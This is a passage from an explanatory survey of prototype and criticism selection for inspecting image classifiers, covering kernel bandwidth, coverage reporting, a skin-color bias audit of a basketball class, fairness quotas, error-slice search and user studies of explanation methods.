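A kernel separates two clusters clearly only if its bandwidth is well below the distance between them. The similarity of 0.9 in the third failure corresponds to a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth 2.2 times that distance. *CodPy* (LeFloch, Mercier and Miryusupov, 2024) says that when estimating the shape of a distribution, too much smoothing can hide important features and too little gives a noisy result.

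The median heuristic, a common rule, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of examples. *regMMD* (2025), a statistics package, uses it by default. The rule can set a bandwidth too wide to separate clusters. The ten airplanes form 45 pairs, of which 18 are of the same type. If the toy plane is farther from the airliners than they are from each other, the median is the distance between an airliner in flight and a parked one. These two types then have a similarity of 0.61, and the squared MMD with an airliner in flight as the only prototype is 0.11 instead of 0.26.

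Software can also define the Gaussian kernel differently. The package leaves out the 2 in the formula, so two examples at the median distance have a similarity of 0.37 rather than 0.61. An inspector who reports only that she used the median heuristic hasn't given others enough information to repeat her selection.

Experiments give conflicting results on how well the rule works. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) used MMD to test whether two clouds of points differed by more than a set tolerance. The test detected the difference 90% of the time with a bandwidth of 0.3 times the median distance, 33% at the median and 4% at twice the median. But *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) found that the median did about as well as the best of five fixed bandwidths, while the smallest and largest did worse.

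The two experiments used different data, so both results can be right. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) advises choosing the bandwidth carefully for each dataset. But all three works compare whole samples, and none of their tests measured which clusters a short summary leaves out.

Some researchers avoid choosing a single bandwidth by adding up kernels with several, as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does to make MMD more robust. The squared MMD for an average of kernels is the average of their separate values. If a narrow kernel gives A and B a similarity of 0 and a wide one gives them 0.9, the result for a lone airliner in flight is 0.15, so the missing cluster is still visible. With one narrow kernel and four wide ones, the result falls to 0.09, so the inspector would learn more from the separate values.

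The same paper centers its bandwidths on the average squared distance instead of the median, which makes them sensitive to outliers. In the second failure, the median rule gives a bandwidth of 2, and the average rule gives about 3.1. The five distant examples widen the kernel enough to raise the similarity between the two large clusters from 0.61 to 0.81.

For choosing pictures to show a person, it seems best to start with the median as the bandwidth, then repeat the selection at about a half and a third of it. If a new kind of picture appears as the kernel narrows, the inspector should decide whether it is different enough to matter. In the takeoff example, the first prototype changes from the takeoff picture to one of the common kinds once the bandwidth falls below 0.79, which shows her that the first choice depended on the bandwidth.

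### Choosing the number of prototypes

One way to choose the number of prototypes is to stop when another would add nothing. Roy Chaudhuri and colleagues' version of PAM's BUILD phase detects when no remaining candidate would bring any example closer to a prototype. For the ten airplanes, this happens after three prototypes. In real data, almost every new prototype brings some example a little closer, so someone has to decide how small a gain is too small. A small cluster may fall below that limit, because the gain from adding a prototype there depends on the cluster's size as well as its distance from the existing prototypes.

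Other methods balance several aims. *PUFFIN* (2026), which groups parts of proteins into units, scored different numbers of prototypes on how many biological functions they covered, how clearly each group was linked to a function and how diverse the groups were. The best score came with 1,024 prototypes. Coverage stayed roughly constant as the number grew, so it couldn't have determined the choice alone. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that can give a cluster more than one prototype. It rewards prototypes for being close to members of their own cluster and penalizes them for being close to members of other clusters.

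Knowing beforehand whether a class has several clusters would also help. Bai and Zhi split each class in two with k-means and measure how much of its squared spread the split removes. In the takeoff example, it removes 90%. The inspector needs a baseline to interpret that figure, because splitting a single bell curve on a line already removes about 64%.

On CIFAR-100 this measure was misleading. The split removed 17% of the spread within the original classes but only 13% within the broad groups, although each broad group contains five of those classes. This is partly because a split in two can remove at most a quarter of the spread among five clusters that are all equally far apart. A low value doesn't show that a class has only one cluster. Another of Bai and Zhi's measures, the number of directions in which a class spreads out, did rise, from 10.3 for the original classes to 14.2 for the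 broad groups.

Random pictures are a useful check, but the inspector would have to look at 59 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing a cluster that makes up 5% of a class. Even very large samples can miss rarer clusters. *Scarf enables a highly memory-efficient analysis of large-scale single-cell genomics data* drew ten random samples from each of several collections of a million or more cells. In three of the collections, the smallest cluster was missing from two to four of the ten samples.

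### When a summary is safe, and what to report beside it

A summary is a reasonably safe guide to the kinds of example in a class if nearly every example closely resembles a prototype and this remains true with a narrower kernel. The inspector can check what "closely" means by looking at a few pairs of pictures at the chosen distance. If an airliner in flight and a parked airliner count as close, the distance is too large for her purpose.

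The most useful caption for each prototype is the number of examples that closely resemble it, followed by the number that resemble no prototype. For the ten airplanes with two prototypes, the captions would be "6 of 10" and "3 of 10", with a note that one picture resembles neither. Any criticism needs a similar count and the sign of its witness value.

Monke and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a prototype represents a cluster only if it is closer to the cluster's center than the average member is. Under this rule, the takeoff picture represents neither of the large clusters. But applying the rule requires finding the clusters first, and the inspector can count close resemblances without doing so.

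She could also report the largest distance from any example to its nearest prototype. Gingerich, Goods and Frost (2025), in *Benchmarking sketching methods on spatial transcriptomics data*, use a measure of this kind, called the Hausdorff distance, to find gaps in a selection. In the second failure this distance is 8, a clear sign that the prototypes miss part of the class. They prefer a version that gives less influence to extreme points. That is sensible for noisy data, but a version that ignored the farthest 5% of examples would give 0 here, because the small cluster makes up just under 5% of the class.

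The largest distance is also a poor guide in the takeoff example. It is 1 for the takeoff picture and 2 for an airliner in flight, so minimizing it would select the misleading takeoff picture. It should therefore supplement the counts rather than replace them.

A distance of 8 means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. *Machine Learning insights on the Z3 3HDM with Dark Matter* (2026), a particle physics study, deals with this by drawing 25 random sets of the same size and dividing their largest gap by that of the chosen set. A ratio above 1 means the chosen set covers the data better than random sets do. The inspector could report this ratio with the bandwidth, the number of prototypes and how she chose them. She should also mention any kind of picture that appeared when she narrowed the kernel or asked for one more prototype.

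## What summaries show about subgroups and outliers

A count beside each prototype shows how many pictures resemble it. An inspector may also care about a trait that the similarity scores don't measure, such as which airline's colors a plane carries. In classes that include people, the trait may be race or sex. Stock and Cisse looked for a problem involving such traits in the ImageNet class "basketball", whose pictures often show players.

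### The basketball audit

Stock and Cisse selected prototypes and criticisms by how many tiny changes a picture could take before the classifier changed its label. They then recorded the share of these pictures that showed at least one Black person and the share that showed at least one white person. Some pictures show both, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

| Pictures | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
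|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

They concluded that the model had learned a biased representation of basketball, in which pictures of Black people are the typical ones. This argument depends on the first row of the table, because if 78% of the training images had shown a Black person, the prototypes would have matched the data.

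Stock and Cisse then searched the internet for pairs of similar photographs that differed mainly in the skin color of the people. ResNet-101 labeled every photograph of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels. For one correctly labeled picture, they also uncovered the parts of the image in order of importance to the prediction. They report that the most important parts showed the player's jersey and skin.

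The audit has several weaknesses. Stock and Cisse inspected "a reduced subset" of the prototypes and criticisms but don't give its size. Their percentages would fit as few as nine prototypes and ten criticisms. Nine random training images would include at least seven with a Black person about 12% of the time, so 78% would not be remarkable among nine prototypes. The contrast between prototypes and criticisms is stronger evidence, because even with groups this small, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Another weakness is that the examples they display come from the test images, while the first row of the table describes the training images.

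They chose the pairs by hand and don't say how many they tried. Someone who searches long enough can find striking pairs even if a classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with race. Clothing is another possible explanation. The caption of the figure showing the important parts mentions the writing on the jersey and then the ball, but not skin. If photographs of professional games show more Black players and more printed jerseys, a classifier that relies on jerseys could produce the same table. A better test would edit two copies of one photograph, changing only the skin color in the first and only the jersey in the second.

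The audit is therefore decent evidence that the classifier's label was more stable in pictures of Black players, but much weaker evidence that skin color was the reason. Stock and Cisse also found that the model very often labeled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", which again doesn't separate the effect of the person from that of the clothes.

They were unsure why a class with balanced training images would produce such a bias. One hypothesis is that Black people appear more often in the basketball class than in the other classes. Suppose 5% of the pictures in the other classes show a Black person and 40% show a white person. Black people would then appear about 11 times as often in basketball pictures as in the others, and white people only 1.4 times as often. Skin color would help the classifier separate the classes, even though it is balanced within the basketball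 class. Interpreting the shares in a summary therefore requires two base rates, one for the class and one for the other classes.

### What a short summary can miss

A subgroup that makes up 2% of a class is absent from ten random examples 82% of the time. If one member does appear, it makes up 10% of the sample, five times the subgroup's true share. Accuracy may not reveal a problem with the subgroup either, because a classifier that fails on half of it loses only one percentage point of accuracy on the class.

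A summary can also miss a larger subgroup if its members don't form a cluster. If k-medoids picks one airliner in flight and one parked, and breaks ties at random, it misses all three planes in the one airline's colors 44% of the time.

Choosing more varied pictures doesn't solve this. *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (2018) scores variety with a determinant, much as MMD-critic does for its criticisms. It shows one row of pictures that is diverse by this measure but unbalanced by gender or race, and another that is balanced but not diverse. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) says that without information about gender, a program that diversifies pictures will vary unimportant features such as the background. A summary of the class "doctor" might then show only men, in a hospital ward, an office and an operating room.

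### Quotas for named groups

If the data has group labels, a selection method can guarantee each group a place in the summary. The method in *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization* (Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern, 2019) lets the user set the number of prototypes from each group. The paper's example is an image search for "CEO". Google's results once showed a much larger share of men than there was among real CEOs. If 70% of CEOs are men, a summary of ten pictures could include three women to match the real proportion, or five on the grounds that gender is not part of what defines a CEO. The user has to decide which is fair and should tell viewers, who might otherwise think that half of CEOs are women when they see five in ten.

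Their method builds on k-center, which tries to make the largest distance from any example to its nearest prototype as small as possible. For two groups, it works as follows:

1. Pick any example, then repeatedly add the one farthest from those already chosen, ignoring the groups.
2. If one group has too many prototypes, replace some of them with members of the other group from the same cluster.
3. If that isn't enough, the remaining clusters with a prototype from the larger group contain only that group. Choose its allotted prototypes again within those clusters, and fill the other group's remaining places with any of its members.

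The largest distance is then at most five times the best possible under the same quotas. The bound rises to eleven times for three groups, but Kleindessner and colleagues never saw a large gap in their experiments. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

Quotas make the problem harder in theory. With quotas, a slower algorithm guarantees a solution within a factor of three of the optimum, compared with a factor of two without them. Thejaswi (2026) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximation of the Fair k-Center Problem* that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below three unless P = NP, even when there are two groups and the quota is at least one prototype from each. *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (2026) studies a more flexible rule that sets a minimum and a maximum for each group.

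How much a quota increases the total distance depends on where the group lies. If the inspector asks for two prototypes, one of them in the airline's colors, she can have one of that airline's planes in flight and a parked airliner from another airline. The total distance is 1, the same as without the quota. But if she reserves one of the two places for toys, the parked airliners lose their prototype and the total rises to 3.

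A method that sets outliers aside before summarizing the rest may discard more of one group than of others. *Facility Location and k-Median with Fair Outliers* (2025) adds a constraint against this. Its algorithm scored close to 1 on a measure of unfairness, while unconstrained versions scored as high as 2 on banking data and 13 on artificial data. The constraint worsened the clustering objective only modestly.

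All these methods need to know who belongs to which group. Assigning those labels automatically is risky. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* warns that using an imperfect gender classifier's labels to diversify a summary can magnify that classifier's biases. A quota also doesn't show how the classifier being summarized treats a group. It would put white players among the basketball prototypes and so hide the imbalance that Stock and Cisse noticed. For an audit, it is better to select without quotas first, compare each group's share of the summary with its base rate, and then summarize each group separately.

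### Comparing groups with shared examples

Separate summaries are hard to compare. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* shows this with yearbook photographs of female students. Two random samples of 250 photographs from the 1990s produced summaries with no photograph in common, so a viewer could easily think the samples came from different populations.

The paper's solution is to choose one set of examples for all the datasets and give each example a separate weight in each dataset. The result is a coreset, a small weighted set that stands in for a larger one, with a low MMD to every dataset. The shared photographs had similar weights in the two samples from the 1990s. Photographs with straight hair had more weight in the 2000s, and those with bangs and wavy hair had more in the 1990s.

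The inspector could use this to compare the true airplanes with the pictures that a classifier labels "airplane". For the classifier that relies on blue sky, the second group is the six airliners in flight and four gulls. If different types of picture have a similarity of 0, the weights are:

| Shared example | Weight among true airplanes | Weight among predicted airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner in flight | 0.6 | 0.6 |
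| Parked airliner | 0.3 | 0 |
| Toy plane | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gull | 0 | 0.4 |

She can see at once what the classifier leaves out and what it wrongly includes. She could also compare one airline's planes with all the others, or the classifier's correct predictions with its mistakes.

The paper also tested whether shared examples can predict how well a classifier will do on new data. It divided handwritten digits into two datasets, one with more low digits and one with more high digits, and trained three classifiers on the first. On the second, a neural network was 85% accurate, a random forest 71% and a decision tree 59%. Of the 21 shared examples that were much more representative of the second dataset, the network got two wrong, the forest three and the tree nine, which matches the order of their accuracy. Of 20 criticisms, they got seven, six and nine wrong, respectively. A set of about 20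 examples can reveal a large problem but is too small to measure it. Both sets identified the weakest classifier, but they ranked the other two differently, despite a gap of 14 points in accuracy.

### Five meanings of "atypical"

The inspector also has to know why a picture is an exception, because different kinds of exception need different responses. A criticism may be atypical in at least five ways, and several may apply at once.

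| Sense | A way to measure it | Criticisms that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the rest | Low similarity to other members of the class | Breiman and Cutler's outlier score; ProtoDash's distance rule |
| Near a class boundary | A tiny change flips the predicted label | Those in the basketball audit |
| Mislabeled | Similar pictures have a different label | None by design |
| Low in confidence | The model gives the label a low probability | Those from selection by confidence |
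| Badly covered by prototypes | A large witness value, or a place outside every ball | MMD-critic's criticisms; set cover's uncovered examples |

The table omits K-medoids and the Bayesian Case Model because they don't select criticisms. MMD-critic's diversity term can also lead it to select isolated pictures, despite their low witness values.

The distinctions also matter in training, where two pictures that both look like exceptions can affect a model quite differently. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, followed four groups of car and truck pictures: correctly labeled central pictures, pictures near the boundary, pictures far from their class, and central pictures with the wrong label. When the researchers kept the learning rate high instead of halving it, the network learned the distant and mislabeled pictures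 faster and the other two groups more slowly.

The CIFAR airplanes on white backgrounds are criticisms from MMD-critic, so they are exceptions in the last sense in the table. They aren't necessarily hard to classify, and may even be easier because nothing else is in the picture. Bodria and colleagues don't report what share of the airplanes have a white background, so we can't tell from the selection whether it is 2% or 20%. The inspector could estimate the share from a random sample, then compare the classifier's error rate on those planes with its rate on the others.

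The criticisms from *MARGIN* can fit several rows of the table. *MARGIN* tested them by giving each new handwritten digit the label of the most similar criticism. This produced significantly more errors than using MMD-critic's criticisms. *MARGIN* counts that as a success because it assumes criticisms should be the least helpful examples for classification.

That assumption is doubtful. Mislabeled pictures, isolated pictures and ten copies of one strange digit would all do well on this test. A parked airliner that revealed a missing cluster would do badly, because it would help to classify the other parked airliners. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) found that atypical examples can be excellent training data. They ranked handwritten digits by how large a change was needed to flip the label, a more precise version of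 Stock and Cisse's measure. A network trained on only the 5,000 least typical digits was nearly 99% accurate, and the least typical digits worked better than the most typical at every training set size they tried. On the harder CIFAR-10 pictures, 5,000 examples from the middle of the ranking worked best, giving 77% accuracy, and several of the CIFAR-10 outliers had wrong labels.

Carlini and colleagues compared five measures of how well a dataset represents an example. They used the change needed to flip the example's label, confidence, agreement among several networks, the effect of further training on other data, and whether a network could still classify the example after training with added noise that prevents it from memorizing rare cases. The measures were strongly correlated overall, so an example that is an exception by one measure is often an exception by the others.

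The disagreements helped separate small but genuine groups from errors. Handwritten 1s with serifs were easy for ordinary networks but hard for those trained with noise, which suggests that they are a rare style a network can learn if it has access to the details. Networks were highly confident about some "shirts" that looked like dresses, but these pictures lay close to the boundary, and the networks trained with noise failed on them. Carlini and colleagues call these memorized exceptions and expect many to be ambiguous or mislabeled. A network can therefore be highly confident about a training picture that isn't typical.

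Low confidence doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) made a small dataset in which one class had 90% of the examples, and gave five examples in each class the wrong label. The ten examples that a standard detector ranked as most likely to be mislabeled all came from the smaller class. After they calibrated the model, so that its confidence matched how often it was right, the top ten included examples from both classes. An inspector who deleted the top-ranked pictures without calibrating the model first might remove a minority group and keep the mislabeled pictures.

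### Searching for errors directly

If the inspector mainly wants to know where the classifier fails, she can search for *error slices*, which are groups of similar examples with an unusually high error rate, instead of exceptions. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding coherent groups whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set amount. The search needs pictures the model did not see in training, because a modern network may make almost no mistakes on its training data.

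*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "blonde hair", and then use them to predict the label. The method finds the concepts that contribute most to the model's errors, clusters the misclassified pictures by those concepts, and lists the concepts that define each cluster.

They tested it on four datasets with known problem groups: land birds over water and water birds over land; blond men and women with heavy makeup; cats outdoors and dogs indoors; and two rare combinations of digits. For each group, they counted how many of the ten most representative pictures in the best-matching slice belonged to the group. The table shows the average share of such pictures for one training method. Domino is an earlier search method that uses embeddings shared by images and text.

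| Dataset | k-means | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 9% | 62% | 83% |
| Faces | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| Cats and dogs | 15% | 86% | 91% |
| Sums of digits | 8% | 41% | 100% |

The k-means results are the most relevant to prototypes because k-means, like many prototype methods, groups pictures by similarity alone. It almost never isolated the groups on which the model failed, so a summary based on similarity is a poor substitute for a search for errors.

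CB-SLICE's lead over Domino is less conclusive. Konforti and colleagues gave their models concept labels that included the birds' backgrounds and the digits' color, which partly define the groups they were looking for. The inspector's classifier probably has no such concepts, so she would have to train another model. Knowing the groups in advance also makes the test easier to score than real use would be. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that real error slices have no correct answer to compare with, and that different people may describe the same pictures in very different ways.

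Error searches also need examples to make their results understandable. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) argues that slices found in embedding space are often regions without a clear meaning. Programs can describe these slices in words, but the descriptions may be wrong. For one group of misclassified pictures of women, one program gave the explanation "native" and Domino gave "man". Someone who looked at a few of the pictures could reject both.

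Examples can also reveal a weakness before it causes an error. The criticisms in the basketball audit were pictures whose labels changed after a tiny alteration. Searching only misclassified pictures would have missed any that the classifier still labeled correctly.

But pictures of failures can suggest too many explanations. For *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers who develop image models. One had looked at the burger pictures on which a food detector did worst and found bread, fries and other dishes in the background, but couldn't tell whether the bread, the fries, both or neither had caused the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that the engineers seldom tested such explanations and often went straight to changing the model or the data.

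*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses a simple test, comparing the error rate on examples of a class that have an attribute with the rate on those that don't. Suppose the inspector has 1,000 new pictures of airplanes and the classifier misses 50. If it misses 10 of the 20 planes in one airline's colors and 40 of the other 980, the error rates are 50% and about 4%. With only 20 planes, the true rate for that airline could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, but even 27% is well above 4%. If all ten missed planes were photographed at night, she should compare the error rates at night and by day for the other airlines before she blames the colors.

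## Do prototypes and criticisms help people?

Researchers have to test whether people understand a classifier, because an inspector may feel that she does after studying three or four pictures, even when she doesn't. The papers that introduced the Bayesian Case Model and MMD-critic each report such an experiment, as do Stock and Cisse. In all three, people sorted new items into groups. Other researchers have asked people to predict what an AI system will do, which is closer to the inspector's job.

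Experiments of either kind are uncommon. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that prototypes should be used much more widely for data such as loan records, because people naturally judge a new case by how much it resembles a typical one. But they acknowledge that researchers rarely test explanations on people, that these tests often measure satisfaction rather than performance, and that the expected benefits remain largely unproven in applied settings.

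### Recipes and word lists

To test the Bayesian Case Model, Kim and colleagues asked 24 people to sort 16 recipes each, for 384 answers in total. People saw only a recipe's ingredients and assigned it to one of four to six clusters. They saw each cluster as the ingredients of its prototype in half of the questions, and as the top ingredients from the topic model LDA in the other half. Both lists had the same number of ingredients. Kim and colleagues also reran LDA until its clusters were easy to recognize, so poor LDA clusters don't explain the result.

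People sorted 85.9% of the recipes correctly with prototypes (about 165 of 192) and 71.3% with LDA's lists (about 137 of 192). They took about 32 seconds per question in both cases. The published test statistic matches a calculation that treats all 384 answers as independent, but each person gave 16 of them, so the uncertainty may be larger than the statistic implies. Still, a gap of almost 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Prototypes may have helped because a real recipe shows which ingredients go together, while a list of common ingredients can mix several dishes.

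In a questionnaire afterward, people showed no significant preference for either format. They apparently didn't notice that they had done better with prototypes. Many studies only ask people how helpful an explanation was, and they could miss a difference like this.

The experiment supports showing people examples instead of word lists, but it doesn't show that a carefully chosen example is better than any other, because it had no control with random examples. An ordinary chili recipe from the same cluster might have worked as well as the prototype, which would mean that the advantage came from showing a whole recipe.

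### The pilot study of criticisms

The MMD-critic experiment did include random examples. Each question showed six related groups of animals, such as the red fox and the kit fox, and a new picture that belonged to one of them. Everyone answered questions under four conditions. In one, they saw 100 pictures of each kind of animal. In the other three, they saw fewer pictures, the same number each time.

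| What people saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random pictures | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the pictures | 56% | 1.86 |

People took the longest when they saw all the pictures, which helped them no more than a few random ones did. One participant wrote that the prototypes and criticisms were less confusing than searching for patterns "in a ton of images". Another said that the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes, which would be a good reason to show both.

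But the paper reports only four participants, all men, and Kim and colleagues' slides list three. Jitkrittum, who presented the paper to a reading group, included the "3-4 human subjects" among his questions about it. Each person answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, so four people would have given 72 answers that counted, or about 18 per condition.

With so few answers, the gap between 87.5% and 75% is about two questions. Even the gap between 87.5% and 55%, roughly 16 right answers against 10, would arise by chance about 6% of the time if every answer were independent.

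The criticisms also slowed people down by about a third. Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if people can predict its results correctly and efficiently, and the two goals conflict here. People gave 0.72 correct answers per minute with prototypes alone and 0.64 with criticisms added.

Kim and colleagues called the experiment a pilot and planned a larger one, but others have treated its result as more settled. Two years later, Stock and Cisse wrote that criticisms "are known to improve" a person's mental model of the data, and in 2025 *SAMOSA* still cited the pilot as evidence for the value of criticisms.

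### A larger test with seven conditions

Stock and Cisse then ran a much larger test with paid online workers. For each question, workers saw six pictures from each of six classes and assigned a new picture to one of the classes, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. The six pictures from a class were either all prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms. They were selected by Stock and Cisse's own method, which is based on tiny changes to each picture, by MMD-critic, or by the classifier's confidence. This gave six conditions, and a seventh used random pictures.

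| Selection method | Six prototypes | Three prototypes, three criticisms | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and Cisse's | 55.0% | 57.1% | +2 |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% | −3 |
| Confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% | −3 |

With random pictures, people were right 49.8% of the time. The paper's numbers show a gain from adding criticisms only for Stock and Cisse's method and losses for the other two, although its text says that adding them "always helps".

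However, none of these differences is clearly larger than chance variation. The paper gives each percentage a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. That figure fits the standard error of an average over roughly 230 answers, which is the number each condition would have if the 1,600 valid answers were spread evenly. It is too small to be the standard deviation of single right-or-wrong answers, which would be about 50 points at this level of accuracy. If so, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and a gap would need to be about nine points to stand out clearly from chance, while the largest gap in the experiment was less than eight.

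Combining the three methods gives a slightly more precise estimate. On average, replacing three prototypes with criticisms lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, with a margin of error of about five points. A general gain as large as the pilot's 12.5 points therefore looks unlikely for this kind of task, but a gain or loss of a few points remains possible. The pilot used closely related animals, and criticisms may matter more when the groups are hard to tell apart.

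Stock and Cisse would have needed about 1,600 answers in each condition, rather than 1,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. They also discarded answers that took less than 20 seconds or more than three minutes. The lower limit removes careless clicks, but also quick correct answers, which a good set of pictures should produce more often.

The comparison with random pictures matters most to an inspector, because she can draw six random pictures without any special method. The best condition beat random pictures by seven points, though that difference could still be due to chance. MMD-critic's prototypes beat them by about three points.

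### Knowing the class without knowing the classifier

These experiments measured how well people learned the groups, and none tested whether people could predict a separate model's output. Kim and colleagues described their pilot as a test of whether people could predict "the method's results", but those results were the kinds of animal shown in the pictures. Stock and Cisse used a classifier to choose the pictures but scored people's answers against the true class.

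Suppose a summary of the classifier that relies on blue sky has taught someone what airplanes look like, and she then sees a gull against a blue sky. If she says it isn't an airplane, any of these experiments would count her answer as correct. But the same answer would be wrong if she were asked to predict the classifier's output, because the classifier would label the gull an airplane. A summary that described the classifier perfectly might even lower people's scores in a sorting task, because they would learn the classifier's mistakes.

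Some experiments do test people on the model itself. In *Tree Space Prototypes*, Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020) asked participants to predict the output of a tree ensemble. Participants did better with prototypes than with Shapley values, which score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. This is direct evidence that prototypes can help people predict a model's output. But the experiment compares two forms of explanation, so by itself it doesn't show how much the choice of examples matters.

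Researchers have also tested people on models that have prototypes built in. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), online workers saw a photograph of an animal or a car with the ten prototypes that the classifier had matched to it most strongly, and guessed which class the classifier had picked. The paper reports severe problems with one model, ProtoPool, because a single prototype can belong to several classes, which leaves people unable to tell which class it supports.

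*HIVE* (2021) tested ProtoTree, which matches parts of a picture with prototypes at each step of a decision tree. When people judged its predictions from these matches, they scored 53.6%, and the score was 52.8% in a version of the task that took account of the tree. Neither score was clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The study also found that the models' measure of similarity differed from people's judgments. This difference may be larger for the inspector's classifier, which doesn't use prototypes to make its predictions.

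### Predicting a system's advice

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) distinguished understanding a system from being persuaded by it. Participants imagined having diabetes, and a program advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw no explanation. Another saw rules, such as the temperature above which the advice would change. A third saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and a similar one in which the opposite advice had been correct.

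In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations and then predicted the program's advice in 30 new ones. Neither the rules nor the examples made these predictions significantly more accurate. Only the rules helped people name the factor that had decided the advice. People's ratings of how well they understood the program were unrelated to how well they predicted its advice.

Another 45 people took part in the second experiment, in which the program's advice was wrong a third of the time. They knew this from feedback during practice. Both those who saw examples and those who saw rules followed the advice significantly more often than those who saw no explanation, including when it was wrong, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions.

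Karolczak and Stefanowski expect a prototype to make people more critical, because a person who sees one that doesn't match her own idea of the class will stop and think. The insulin examples seem to have had the opposite effect. But they explained single decisions rather than a class, and one of them always showed the advice succeeding, which is bound to be reassuring. Each group also had about 15 people, so the experiments could reliably detect only large effects and may have missed a modest improvement in prediction.

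### Predicting when a classifier will fail

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, used a task much like the inspector's. A classifier labeled sports pictures as being about baseball or not. The study showed 149 people 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. For each picture, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's, and then learned the classifier's actual label. In the last two blocks, some participants also saw the picture's four nearest neighbors, based on the features the classifier used.

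| Correct predictions out of 20 | Picture only | With neighbors in blocks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Block 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Block 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The neighbors clearly helped, most of all in the last block. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every block, so someone who labeled the pictures correctly and always expected the classifier to agree would have scored 14 without learning anything about it. People without neighbors scored below 14 because they expected mistakes in the wrong places. People with neighbors ended up at 14.3.

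Participants did better when more of the neighbors belonged to the class that the classifier would choose. They may therefore have learned only to pick the most common class among the neighbors, rather than anything about how the classifier works. That rule could be enough for predicting a single label.

Seeing the neighbors also made people less accurate when they labeled the pictures themselves. People who saw only the picture labeled about 98% correctly. Among those who saw neighbors, accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the blocks with neighbors. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately picked many pictures whose neighbors belonged to the other class, so the effect may be smaller with ordinary pictures. Even so, an inspector should decide what a picture shows before looking at its neighbors.

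Examples may also help people predict a program's actions. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people used prototypes to predict what a program driving a simulated racing car would do. They rated prototypes sampled by an algorithm about as highly as hand-picked ones, though they slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for every action except acceleration. This suggests that automatically selected prototypes are nearly as useful, but the ratings are opinions, and the recipe experiment showed that opinions can fail to reflect a large difference in performance.

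### Typical examples and nearest neighbors

Showing someone the nearest neighbor can hide a classifier's mistake. If the classifier labels a gull "airplane", the most similar picture with that label may be another gull, or a small airliner against the same blue sky, so the label looks reasonable. Showing a typical airplane instead would make the mismatch obvious.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this idea on 98 English speakers with digits from Kannada, an Indian script. Each person saw 36 digits labeled by a neural network, and half of the labels were wrong. Three training examples of the predicted class appeared beside each digit. For one group, these were the nearest neighbors according to the network. For the other, they were examples close to the class's typical form, which Ford and Keane computed as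 the median of each pixel over the class.

Their method compares examples with this typical form only in the parts of the image that matter most to the network's predictions. The score that ranks the examples doesn't involve the new digit, so the chosen examples are close to a summary of the predicted class. On average, they were farther from the new digit than the nearest neighbors were (6.9 compared with 4.9) but closer to the typical form (4.1 compared with 5.5).

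| Result | Nearest neighbors | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments of the network's label | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgments | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Rating of wrong labels (5 = surely correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |

People who saw typical examples were faster and more accurate. They became more suspicious of wrong labels without losing confidence in correct ones. Karolczak and Stefanowski hope for this kind of critical reaction, and the result is among the best evidence that typical examples can help people check a model. As in the recipe experiment, people didn't notice the benefit. The two groups gave similar ratings for the helpfulness of the examples and their own trust in the system.

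The improvement was only five points, however, or about two digits per person. Everyone saw examples of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show how much examples help compared with none. No group saw random examples of the predicted class, which might expose a mismatch almost as well. People also judged labels they could already see, and someone who can tell that a label is wrong may still be unable to predict which digits the network will get wrong.

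### The examples people choose when they teach

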